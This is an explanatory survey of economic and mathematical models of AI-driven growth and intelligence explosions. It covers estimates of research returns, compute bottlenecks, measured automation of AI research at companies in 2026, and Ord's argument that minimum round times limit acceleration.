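To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to their model. New ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, and the extra output pays for more research. They set λ at 1 and β at 3, based on the work of Bloom and colleagues, so r is one third. In one scenario, machines keep improving at the rate they have in business generally, and in the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

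| March 2026 version | Past pattern | Whole economy like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in 2040 | 2.2 percent a year | 9.6 percent a year |
| Income in 2040, compared with steady 2 percent growth | 1.03 times | 2.4 times |
| Income in 2060, compared with steady 2 percent growth | 1.13 times | infinite, if machines can do every task |

The simulations in Jones's slides for a May 2026 talk show slightly faster growth. In the first scenario, income in 2060 is 15 percent above the trend, and in the second, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040.

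The slow scenario has three possible endings, but all three paths look the same for the next 75 years. If machines can eventually do every task, growth explodes. If they can never do the last 3 percent of tasks, growth falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In the intermediate case, the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and growth climbs very slowly towards 19 percent a year.

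The 19 percent shows how close this version of the model is to exploding. Suppose the stock of ideas rises by 1 percent. Machines then get 4.13 percent better at their tasks and people 0.5 percent better. With capital's long-run share of income at 36 percent, output eventually rises by

0.5 + 4.13 × 0.36/0.64 = 2.8 percent

The extra output pays for 2.8 percent more research, which raises the stock of ideas by a third as much, or about 0.95 percent by Jones and Tonetti's more exact figure. The loop returns slightly less than went in. If Φ is this 0.95 and n is population growth, long-run growth is

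Φn/(1−Φ)

or 19 percent when n is 1 percent. With a Φ of 0.9 it would be 9 percent, and from 1 upwards there is no steady rate at all. Raising capital's share from 36 to 38 percent would be enough to push Φ past 1. In the computer scenario, Φ is about 2.

The model is therefore a poor guide to where growth ends up, but a better guide to how long it takes to get there. Even when the feedback loop is twice as strong as an explosion requires, machines take about 40 years to remove the weak links. Jones and Tonetti regard the two scenarios as extremes and expect an outcome between them, but that range still runs from 2.2 to nearly 10 percent growth in 2040.

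In his essay, Jones treats both accelerating growth and "business as usual" as possible. Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 8/21/2026*, relays Jones's warning that the essay is speculative and will probably be wrong in many respects. Jones expects AI to change the world more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. But electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, and self-driving cars are still spreading two decades after the American military's 2005 race for driverless vehicles. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job.

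Weak links don't delay AI's dangers the way they delay its benefits. Jones argues that improving a chain requires strengthening nearly every link but breaking one can ruin it, so someone who uses AI to attack the financial system could do great damage long before AI makes everyone rich.

### How fast the remaining tasks could go

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, accepts most of this reasoning but expects faster growth. He forecasts at least 30 percent a year by 2040, because he thinks robots will match a typical worker at general labour by about 2030. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people will keep for decades include calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth depends on. Other weak links, such as energy, would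 remain, but human labour would no longer be the main one.

He also points out that the data behind the forecasts end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that can learn many different tasks. This is a good reason not to treat the historical pace as a limit. His own date depends on AI's rapid progress at computer work extending to physical work, and on the view that robots now mainly need better hardware and more training. He offers some evidence for this from research on robot dexterity, but success in a laboratory doesn't show that robots can do the same tasks in millions of buildings more cheaply than people.

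Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, questions Jones and Tonetti's assumption that one stock of ideas improves machines at every task by the same percentage. Real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the profits are. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) supports part of this. In its model, machines improve by learning from data, and when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, firms put more capital into the tasks with little data, so automation keeps spreading. However, companies had the same reason to work on bottlenecks throughout the twentieth century, and the historical rate of 1.7 percent a year already includes whatever they achieved.

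Coey also objects that the model doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that speeds up AI research in particular. AI might also raise λ or lower β by helping scientists find and combine earlier work, but the model keeps both fixed. Finally, people often use machines to help with bottleneck tasks, yet in this model a better computer never makes a worker better at a task that people still do. That seems too strict for a nurse or a builder who can ask an AI for advice. Changing the model in these three ways would raise its forecasts, though Coey admits that the changes are much easier to suggest than to model.

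Davidson and colleagues, whose low thresholds do not account for bottlenecks, have also found that automation can overcome bottlenecks if it is fast enough. As a rough guide, the formula q/(1−σ) implies that for output per person to grow by 30 percent a year with σ at 0.3, machines would have to take over about 21 percent of the remaining tasks every year, twelve times the rate since 1950. People did about 19 percent of all tasks in 2023. At the old rate they would still do 14 percent in 2040, and at the faster rate about half a percent. Automation this fast would also require enough machines to do the work, and therefore cheap hardware or very high investment.

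In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that computing power can eventually do all economically valuable work. He divides that work into bottleneck tasks, which growth can't do without, and supplementary ones. As computing power expands, machines take over every bottleneck task, so the bottlenecks disappear and growth follows the growth of computing power. People may keep some of the supplementary tasks. Restrepo agrees with Jones and Tonetti about what happens under full automation, but he leaves open when it will arrive, which is where they and McCluskey disagree.

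### Low measured growth with great abundance

Bottlenecks may hold back measured growth more than they hold back living standards. Statisticians weight each product by its share of spending, so a product that becomes almost free counts for very little in the growth rate. In Coey's two-good economy, measured growth can fall to zero while the output of code keeps growing explosively, if people are willing to replace some housing with code, but not too readily. People may still be vastly richer by the standards of the first year. In the real economy, artificial light became enormously cheaper over two centuries, but little of the benefit appeared in GDP.

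What counts as a substitute also changes. String quartets have not become more productive on stage, but most people now hear them in recordings. If AI companies can turn cheap intelligence into replacements for scarce services, the elasticity of substitution, σ, may rise. Some demand will resist this, because people sometimes specifically want a human performer or nurse. More software also can't replace housing, food or energy, so the possibility of new substitutes weakens the case for slow progress less in those sectors than in anything people can get through a screen.

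### What growth figures can show

Growth data should eventually distinguish Jones and Tonetti's two scenarios. In the computer scenario, growth starts above 4 percent a year and passes 6 percent by 2030, while in the slow scenario it rises by only about 0.2 percentage points by 2040.

Output per hour is a better test than total output, because building a data centre adds to total output during construction, whether or not its AI later makes anyone more productive. Syverson, in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, describes productivity growth as, in effect, the speed limit on improvements in living standards.

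A change as small as the one in the slow scenario would be hard to see in either measure, and the effects that others estimate for the next ten years would be hardly easier to detect. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu put AI's contribution to annual TFP growth at less than 0.1 percentage points, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of his choices, put it at 0.7. American growth varies so much from year to year that Jones could not rule out a doubling of the average rate even when comparing whole decades. A few quarters of data would be enough to detect an explosion already under way, but not an increase of half a point. They also contain almost no information about how growth would respond if machines took over most of the tasks that people still do.

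## Estimates of how fast returns to AI research diminish

Researchers can learn little about AI research from national growth figures, but they can measure how much computing power a program needs to reach a given score and roughly count the people who worked on improving it. They use these two series to estimate r, which must be above 1 for fully automated research to keep speeding up on fixed hardware.

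The Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrates the threshold with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and r is 0.63. If the second takes three papers and the third takes 4.5, they last 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. Then r is 1.7, and an infinite series of doublings would take eight months in total.

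If r were below 1, progress would slow gradually rather than stop at once. With r at 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times better in ten months. Eth and Davidson think this may be similar to how much the leading AI systems now improve in a year, including gains from more hardware.

### How researchers estimate r

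In steady growth, r equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson estimated r this way for computer algorithms of all kinds. The median algorithm improved by 28 percent a year on problems with large datasets, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year, which gives an r of 4. They put little trust in the result, because programmers do many things besides improving algorithms.

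This shortcut works only if both rates have been steady for some time. With a long series of measurements, researchers can instead fit the whole ideas production function and let progress vary randomly around it. Erdil and colleagues tracked the efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024. Its efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added neural networks.

No such record exists for language models. For *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of progress for each field of AI they studied. They started from broad assumptions about the exponents and narrowed them using that rate and the number of papers published in the field each year.

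| Field | Source | Central estimate of r | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95 percent) |
| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | 1.1 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.4 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | 1.6 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Logic solvers | Erdil and colleagues | 3.5 | 1.28–6.90 |
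| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | Ho and Whitfill | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, under a set of limits. Logic solvers check whether a long list of conditions can all be true together. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards.

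Chess has the best data and the lowest estimate, the only one under 1 in the table. For language models, the field closest to automated AI research, even the bottom of the range is slightly above 1. But that range covers only the uncertainty within the model used for the estimate, and that model may fit badly. Erdil and colleagues suggest that any measure of research effort should at least predict progress better than an equation in which effort has no influence. They report that often none of the available measures does.

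Eth and Davidson started from similar estimates and adjusted them by judgement. They allowed up to a doubling of r for improvements made after a model's main training, such as fine-tuning and better tools, and another doubling for new abilities that measures of efficiency miss. That gave an r of roughly 1 to 4, which they then lowered to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had ever more hardware for their experiments.

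All these figures describe past research, but an explosion would depend on r when AI takes over the research. As software approaches the best performance possible on given hardware, r must fall to zero. Eth and Davidson see no reason why that limit should lie just above the first AI able to do all AI research. They expect developers to train such a system with far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests that there would still be plenty of room to make the software more efficient.

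### Papers, staff and growing hardware

Counting papers leaves out ideas that come from other fields. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a technique from computer vision, but a count of language papers excludes the vision research. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate for language models from OpenAI's resources since late 2022. OpenAI's staff doubled about 1.2 times a year, and its spending on computing power about 1.9 times. They gave computing power two thirds of the weight, its approximate share of research spending, so research effort as a whole doubled about 1.7 times a year. Training efficiency doubled about 1.6 times a year. Dividing the efficiency rate by the effort rate, before rounding, gives an r of 0.96, half the estimate from papers.

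This measure has the same fault as the other one, since OpenAI also uses ideas from universities. Academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise r.

The speed of progress is also hard to measure. OpenAI found that the computing power needed to train a program to a fixed standard halved every 25 days for the video game Dota and every 16 months for image recognition. Ho and Whitfill also had to assume that software improved at a constant rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* casts doubt on that assumption. It found that progress sped up on three of four measures of ability around when reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, arrived. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no change in pace.

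Hardware growth is the hardest of these problems to correct for. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older language model designs with and without individual innovations. They could account for an efficiency gain of about 6,900 times between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of about 2,700 came from changes that help more in larger training runs. The other changes improved efficiency by a factor of only 2.6 over those eleven years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the results of this study.

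Such changes might have been worth little if computing power had stayed at its 2012 level. Eth and Davidson raise the possibility that each increase in hardware gave researchers new easy improvements to find, and that these would run out if hardware stayed fixed. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, describes a related problem, which is that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and test.

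### The forecast from λ − β = 0.39

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, used Ho and Whitfill's estimates to forecast the pace of AI progress. Averaging the three fields gave them a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.4 and λ − β is 0.39. With these values, if AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency takes 76 percent as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency, progress would reach ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

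The 0.39 is therefore not an independent measurement, and it is less reliable than the r it was derived from. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas a duplication penalty would make progress less than twice as fast. Ho and Whitfill consider exponents above 1 unrealistic and attribute them to a shortage of data, which makes it hard to estimate λ and β separately even when their ratio is reasonably clear.

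Progress accelerates if the ratio r is high enough, at a rate that depends on the difference between the same two parameters. If r stays at 1.4 but λ falls to 1, a tenfold speed-up takes 23 months instead of 17. If λ falls to 0.5, it takes 44 months. Lower values of r delay the speed-up further, and the ranges for computer vision and reinforcement learning include many values at which it never happens.

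Chan and colleagues also point out that existing estimates of r for AI mostly use training efficiency, whereas the number of AI researchers a data centre can run depends on how efficiently the finished model runs. Better training can produce a more capable model instead of more copies, but nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a more capable one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to efficiency, but they call this assumption questionable.

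### Can researchers replace experiments?

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Automation would multiply the number of researchers without adding hardware for experiments. The effect depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power.

If σ is above 1, more careful thought can make up for fewer experiments, and r above 1 is still enough for an explosion. If σ is exactly 1, a shortage of computing power never blocks progress completely, but extra researchers contribute only in proportion to labour's share of research. With that share at one third, Ho and Whitfill cut r to a third, which lowers their estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and puts all their central estimates below 1. If σ is below 1, experiments eventually limit progress however many researchers there are. Progress could then keep accelerating only if β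 were negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find, and a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to sustain the acceleration.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how much computing power per employee OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace researchers with computing power should respond by using much more computing power per employee. In their equation, σ is the percentage by which computing power per employee rises when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing power.

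One version of the equation gave a σ of 2.58, and another gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The versions differ in what they count as a unit of experimental work. The first counts computation. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computation even as it became cheaper, which suggests that they can easily substitute it for other inputs. The second counts experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. In this version, the same spending went to something that was becoming more expensive, which suggests that other inputs can't replace it.

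The data are too thin to choose between the two versions. There are 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had only one source for computing power used in experiments, a report that OpenAI's research runs used a third as much as its training runs in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This matters most for the second version, where it fixes the number of large experiments in advance. The estimate then reflects only how headcounts changed with prices among companies with equally large training runs. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it could be badly wrong. They also question the first version, because adding the size of training runs to the equation changed the estimate of σ, which shouldn't have happened if raw computing power were the right measure.

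It is unclear whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, better algorithms won't relieve a compute bottleneck, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for training runs in the same proportion. If researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed size, every gain in efficiency lets them run more experiments.

Eth and Davidson are fairly optimistic about small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. A large AI workforce could also find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and work more on prompting or fine-tuning, which need little computing power. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, learning from experiments a thousandth of the size is a one-off gain. To sustain acceleration, AI researchers would have to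 keep finding ways to learn from ever smaller experiments.

Computing power is only one of the inputs that could run short. Cunningham and colleagues treat data as a separate input, since a better algorithm may still need new data to learn from. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. Models can generate their own practice material in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but in biology they may have to wait for laboratory results.

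### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

Using a single r assumes that many weak researchers are equivalent to a few good ones. Tadepalli's counterexample is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe.

Tadepalli therefore divides AI research into tasks that are hard to substitute for one another. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does with a given amount of computing power. Both improve as AI advances, while the human staff and the hardware stay fixed.

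Suppose that only efficiency improves. Machines do ever more work on the tasks they can handle, but people still do a share u of the tasks. Even with unlimited machine work, research effort can't exceed

L u^(−1/(1−σ))

where L is the human staff. The formula is the one that limits output when machines take over part of an economy. With σ between tasks at 0.61, Tadepalli's main assumption, and people doing half the tasks, research effort never exceeds 5.9 times what the staff could do alone.

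Now suppose that only capability improves. AI can do more of the tasks, but the same computing power is spread across all of them. If the hardware can do the work of 1,000 researchers and the company employs 100 people, research effort can never exceed that of 1,100 researchers. Efficiency gains play the same role as population growth in the semi-endogenous model, because they let the same hardware do the work of more researchers.

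An explosion requires both efficiency and the ceiling in the formula to improve fast enough. Tadepalli measures each by its returns, the number of times it doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Efficiency returns and capability returns (those for the ceiling) both have to exceed 1, and the lower of the two determines how strongly progress accelerates in the long run.

### Why efficiency is the closer call

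To estimate efficiency returns, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of staff at leading AI companies, whose number doubled about 1.24 times a year. Estimates of efficiency growth differ greatly, and the last column below shows the returns each would imply by itself.

| Measure of efficiency | Doublings a year | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running a model with a given score on graduate science questions, after removing hardware gains | 1.7 | 1.36 |
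| Computing power to train a language model to a given standard | 1.4 | 1.15 |
| Computing power to train an image classifier to a given standard | 1.3 | 1.07 |
| Language-model gains that don't depend on the size of the training run | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Weighted average | 1.3 | 1.07 |

The first measure gets half the weight because the cost of running a model determines how many copies a company can use. The other three split the rest equally. The result is 1.07, with a 95 percent range of 0.45 to 2.52. Weighting all four equally would lower it to 0.92, so whether the central estimate falls above or below the threshold depends on the weights. Counting computing power for experiments as part of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill did for OpenAI, would lower the central estimate to 0.80.

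Capability is harder to measure because no complete list of AI research tasks exists. Tadepalli uses the time horizon calculated by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. This is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. To convert this into a share of research, Tadepalli used the distribution of working time across short and long tasks in METR's collection to estimate that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. Better software, as opposed to more computing power, accounts for an estimated 46 percent of the growth in the horizon. These figures give capability returns of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

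The 60 percent figure is based on few observations. Human completion times are available for 96 of the tasks, of which only 15 took longer than four hours and none took longer than 18.5 hours. Real research projects can last for months and rarely come with automatic scoring. If the calculation includes all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling automates only 30 percent of the remaining work, and capability returns fall to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero as well would lower them to about 0.5 and eliminate the comfortable margin over the threshold.

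Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges of all six inputs.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (an explosion) | 49 percent |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37 percent |
| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7 percent |
| Neither above 1 | 7 percent |

The median capability return in these draws is only 2.01, because the ranges for σ and for the spread of task lengths extend further below the main assumptions than above them. Even so, efficiency returns are lower than capability returns in 80 percent of draws. Explosions never occur in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, and they occur in 85 percent of the fastest fifth. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the variance in the outcome, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24 percent.

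Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The model leaves out experiments, and if Whitfill and Wu's second version is right, explosions would be much rarer than in the simulations. On the other hand, the model assumes that people always keep some tasks. If AI could do all of them, human work would no longer set a ceiling, and an explosion would require only the efficiency condition, which holds in 56 percent of draws. The model also treats AI with better research judgement than any human as merely a more efficient worker.

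### What AI companies observed in 2026

Most of the data behind these estimates come from years when people did nearly all the research. Companies now publish figures on research that AI does itself. The figure closest to Tadepalli's definition of capability comes from Anthropic, which sorted its model development work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. This figure measures how much of the research was automated but not how much progress that work produced, so it isn't an estimate of r.

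AI's share of the code that Anthropic approves is higher still, having risen from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026. But this is a weaker measure of automation, because writing code is only one part of research and people may still direct and check each step. OpenAI reports that it uses AI agents in training, evaluating and securing its future models, which shows how widely it uses AI but not how much of the research AI does. As AI takes over more of the work, research effort grows faster than the number of employees, and estimates of r that divide by headcount alone will increasingly be too high.

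METR's time horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 as a whole, every 131 days since 2023 (the figure Tadepalli uses), and about every three months since 2024, according to Chan and colleagues. These shortening doubling times are evidence that progress has accelerated, but by themselves they do not measure r or the share of research automated, because better software and more computing power both lengthen the horizon. A larger research effort would also speed up progress for a while, whatever the value of β.

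Trials on single pieces of research have had mixed results. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems working on their own found better solutions to one AI safety problem than human experts did. Another automated system wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. But OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Such trials can't measure r or the share of research automated, but they identify work that AI can't yet take over, and Tadepalli's formula implies that such work can hold back the rest.

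Measuring r properly would take experiments on how research is done. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing how many useful algorithms they find. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, though few organisations can afford runs of that size. Chan and colleagues add that companies would need to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems.

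## How the time each round of improvement takes limits acceleration

The estimates of r matter so much partly because they go into the one-exponent growth equation. For software that improves itself, the exponent p in that equation is 1 + λ − β, and any p above 1 leads to a singularity. The equation therefore can't describe progress that keeps speeding up but never reaches infinity.

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argued in August 2026 that this is a product of the equation's form. Economists raise A to a power because doing so conveniently covers both slow and fast growth. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord tries other forms and then accounts for how long each round of improvement takes. He concludes that acceleration without a singularity is more likely than acceleration with one.

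### A test for infinity

The general equation is

dA/dt = f(A)

where f can be any rule that gives the speed of progress at each level of A. At a given level, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ gives the time A needs to reach infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If the integral converges to a finite number, there is a singularity at t*. If it grows without limit, A stays finite at every time. Both results assume that f stays above zero, since progress stops if f reaches zero. If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the integral is 1, so A becomes infinite after one unit of time. If f(A) = A, the integral is the logarithm of A, which grows without limit, and A grows exponentially.

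Now let f(A) = A log A. The percentage growth rate is log A, which keeps rising, so growth is super-exponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which also rises without limit, though very slowly, so A stays finite at every date. A grows as a double exponential, meaning that its logarithm grows exponentially.

The table compares this with a power law. The first doubling takes a year in both columns, and the A log A column uses units in which A starts at 2.

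| Doublings completed | Time with f(A) = kA^1.5 | Time with f(A) = kA log A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 5 | 2.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 10 | 3.3 years | 3.5 years |
| 20 | 3.4 years | 4.4 years |
| 1,000 | 3.4 years | 10 years |

Both systems become a thousand times better in about three and a half years, after ten doublings. It would be hard to tell from those doublings alone which system was heading for infinity.

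In the earlier *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) assumed that computers produce all new knowledge and that their speed rises exponentially with it, which gives the same equation as Yudkowsky's, dy/dt = e^y. He thought this too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. When he let computing power rise only in proportion to knowledge, growth was exponential, but when it rose with the square of knowledge, the model again produced a singularity. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) found an intermediate case, in which computing power is x(1 + log x), where x is knowledge, and growth is double exponential. Squaring the logarithmic factor produced a singularity, while multiplying by a further logarithm of that factor gave triple exponential growth without one.

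Ord suggests that AI research could follow A log A if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number, because researchers learn a little from one another. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred the same form in 2003 for a similar reason. But if researchers duplicate each other's work or ideas get harder to find, growth could easily fall outside this narrow range. Ord concedes that this range would be little more than an interesting footnote if improvement were continuous.

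Growth theorists have sometimes chosen equations to rule out infinite values. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg 2009) quotes a 2007 paper that accepts only equations in which knowledge never becomes infinite in the future and was never zero at a finite date in the past. The only power law that meets both conditions has an exponent of exactly 1. Sandberg objected that a model doesn't have to hold forever to describe the next few decades well. This objection also limits what Ord's argument can show. Ord accepts that a hyperbola could fit AI progress over a huge range of ability before it failed.

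### Improvement in separate rounds

Feedback takes time, but a differential equation assumes that every gain starts helping at once. When a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume climbs in steps short enough that people hear a smooth howl. In AI research a step can last months or years, because a better training method helps with research only after someone has trained a model with it.

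Suppose each round takes a year and adds f(A) to A. If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, A is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million in the following years. If A instead grew continuously at the rate A², it would reach infinity at the end of the first year. With yearly rounds, A is finite at every date, because only a finite number of rounds have taken place by then and each adds a finite amount. This is true for any f, however fast it grows.

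A singularity is still possible if the rounds get shorter. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. Write T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on for the lengths of successive rounds. A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

- the round times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... add up to a finite total, and
- the gains in A from all the rounds add up without limit.

If the round times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and finitely many gains can't add up to infinity. If the gains have a finite total, A stays below a ceiling however many rounds there are. If the round times have a finite total but the gains don't, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, and A rises past every level within that time.

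Larger gains can't make up for rounds that shrink too slowly. In one of Ord's examples, the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, and each multiplies A by 2^A. The total time therefore grows without limit, so there is no singularity. In the other, the nth round adds only 1/n to A, but there is a singularity because the rounds shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01.

A process that reaches a singularity can grow far more slowly for years than one that never does. If A starts at 1, the first process, which has no singularity, raises it to a number with 620 digits after 25 months. The second takes nearly ten years to raise A by 10 and reaches infinity after about a century.

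### Solomonoff's shrinking rounds

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a loop that shortens its own rounds. In Ord's version of it, AI takes over the research that keeps computers getting faster, and runs on those computers. As with Yudkowsky's uploads, each doubling of speed halves the time needed for the next. If the first takes two years, the whole series takes

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

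Both conditions hold, so computing speed becomes infinite after four years.

Solomonoff's original model, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), used continuous equations in which people keep working and a fixed yearly budget buys more and more artificial computer scientists. The cost of computing halves every four years at first, and faster as this research community grows. If a year's budget could buy the equivalent of the whole human research community at the starting price, the equations reach infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth, a little over 21. Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally and predicted only that the community would become at least 100 times larger.

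The result changes if rounds have a minimum length. In this version of the same example, the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, but the halving stops when it would make a round shorter than the minimum.

| Shortest possible round | Improvement after four years | Pace from then on |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | infinite | – |
| One day | 2,048 times | doubles every day |
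| One month | 64 times | doubles every month |
| Six months | 16 times | doubles every six months |
| One year | 8 times | doubles every year |

If each round of improvement takes a minimum time, however short, the growth rate eventually stops rising and growth becomes exponential, at a pace the minimum determines. This assumes that each round multiplies A by the same factor. If each round instead added the same amount to A, growth would eventually become linear. If the factor kept rising from round to round, growth would stay super-exponential, but without a singularity.

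Ord finds the constant factor plausible and derives a sequence of phases from it. AI progress first grows exponentially at the speed of human research. It accelerates as automation shortens the rounds, then returns to exponential growth at a much faster rate once the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally levels off as AI approaches some limit. That limit could be the best possible algorithm, but progress could also level off much earlier because of current chip designs or a lack of training data.

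### How short a round of AI research can be

The limit on acceleration depends on the minimum time a round of improvement takes, which Ord estimates by judgement. An AI agent can rewrite its scaffold, the software that surrounds the model and gives it tools, within seconds. A better way of training a model from scratch takes months to have an effect, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes, because they cover only a small part of what makes AI better. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* ranks the delays similarly, with the shortest for software and the longest for building chip factories.

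Better software can shorten training too. Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that speed up the training of their successors. If this could go on forever, it would satisfy the condition on round times, but they and Ord both expect training time to reach a minimum at some point. A single step that AI can't speed up is enough to limit how short a round can get. Suppose, in an example from neither paper, that a round takes six months, five for research that AI can speed up and one for a training run that it can't. However fast the research becomes, a round still takes at least a month, so rounds can come at most six times as often.

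Companies can run projects side by side, so improvements may arrive every week even if each takes months to develop. This makes progress smoother but doesn't remove the delay. Ord also considers a continuous equation in which the current speed of progress depends on the level of A a fixed time earlier, and it can't produce a singularity either.

The theorem also suggests a way to check forecasts. In Chan and colleagues' forecast of a tenfold speed-up, training efficiency ends up doubling about every two weeks. If AI researchers benefited from the gains only after a new training run, and each round took three months, every round would have to improve efficiency about a hundredfold to keep up that pace. With one-month rounds, the improvement would have to be nearly fivefold. This calculation is an inference from Ord's argument, and it matters less if developers can install many improvements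 without retraining. But the estimates of r don't account for how long each round takes. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, also notes that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily make the next one arrive sooner.

### Rounds in an economy

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies the theorem to AI research, and extending it to whole economies is again an inference. In Kremer's loop between population and technology, a round lasts about a human generation, because people have to grow up before they can invent anything or have children. If a generation takes 25 years and the population can at most triple in that time, it can't grow faster than about 4.5 percent a year. Long childhoods would have ruled out von Foerster's infinite population in November 2026, even if parents had kept having more children as they got richer. But they don't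 explain why the acceleration ended when it did, because population growth peaked at less than half this limit.

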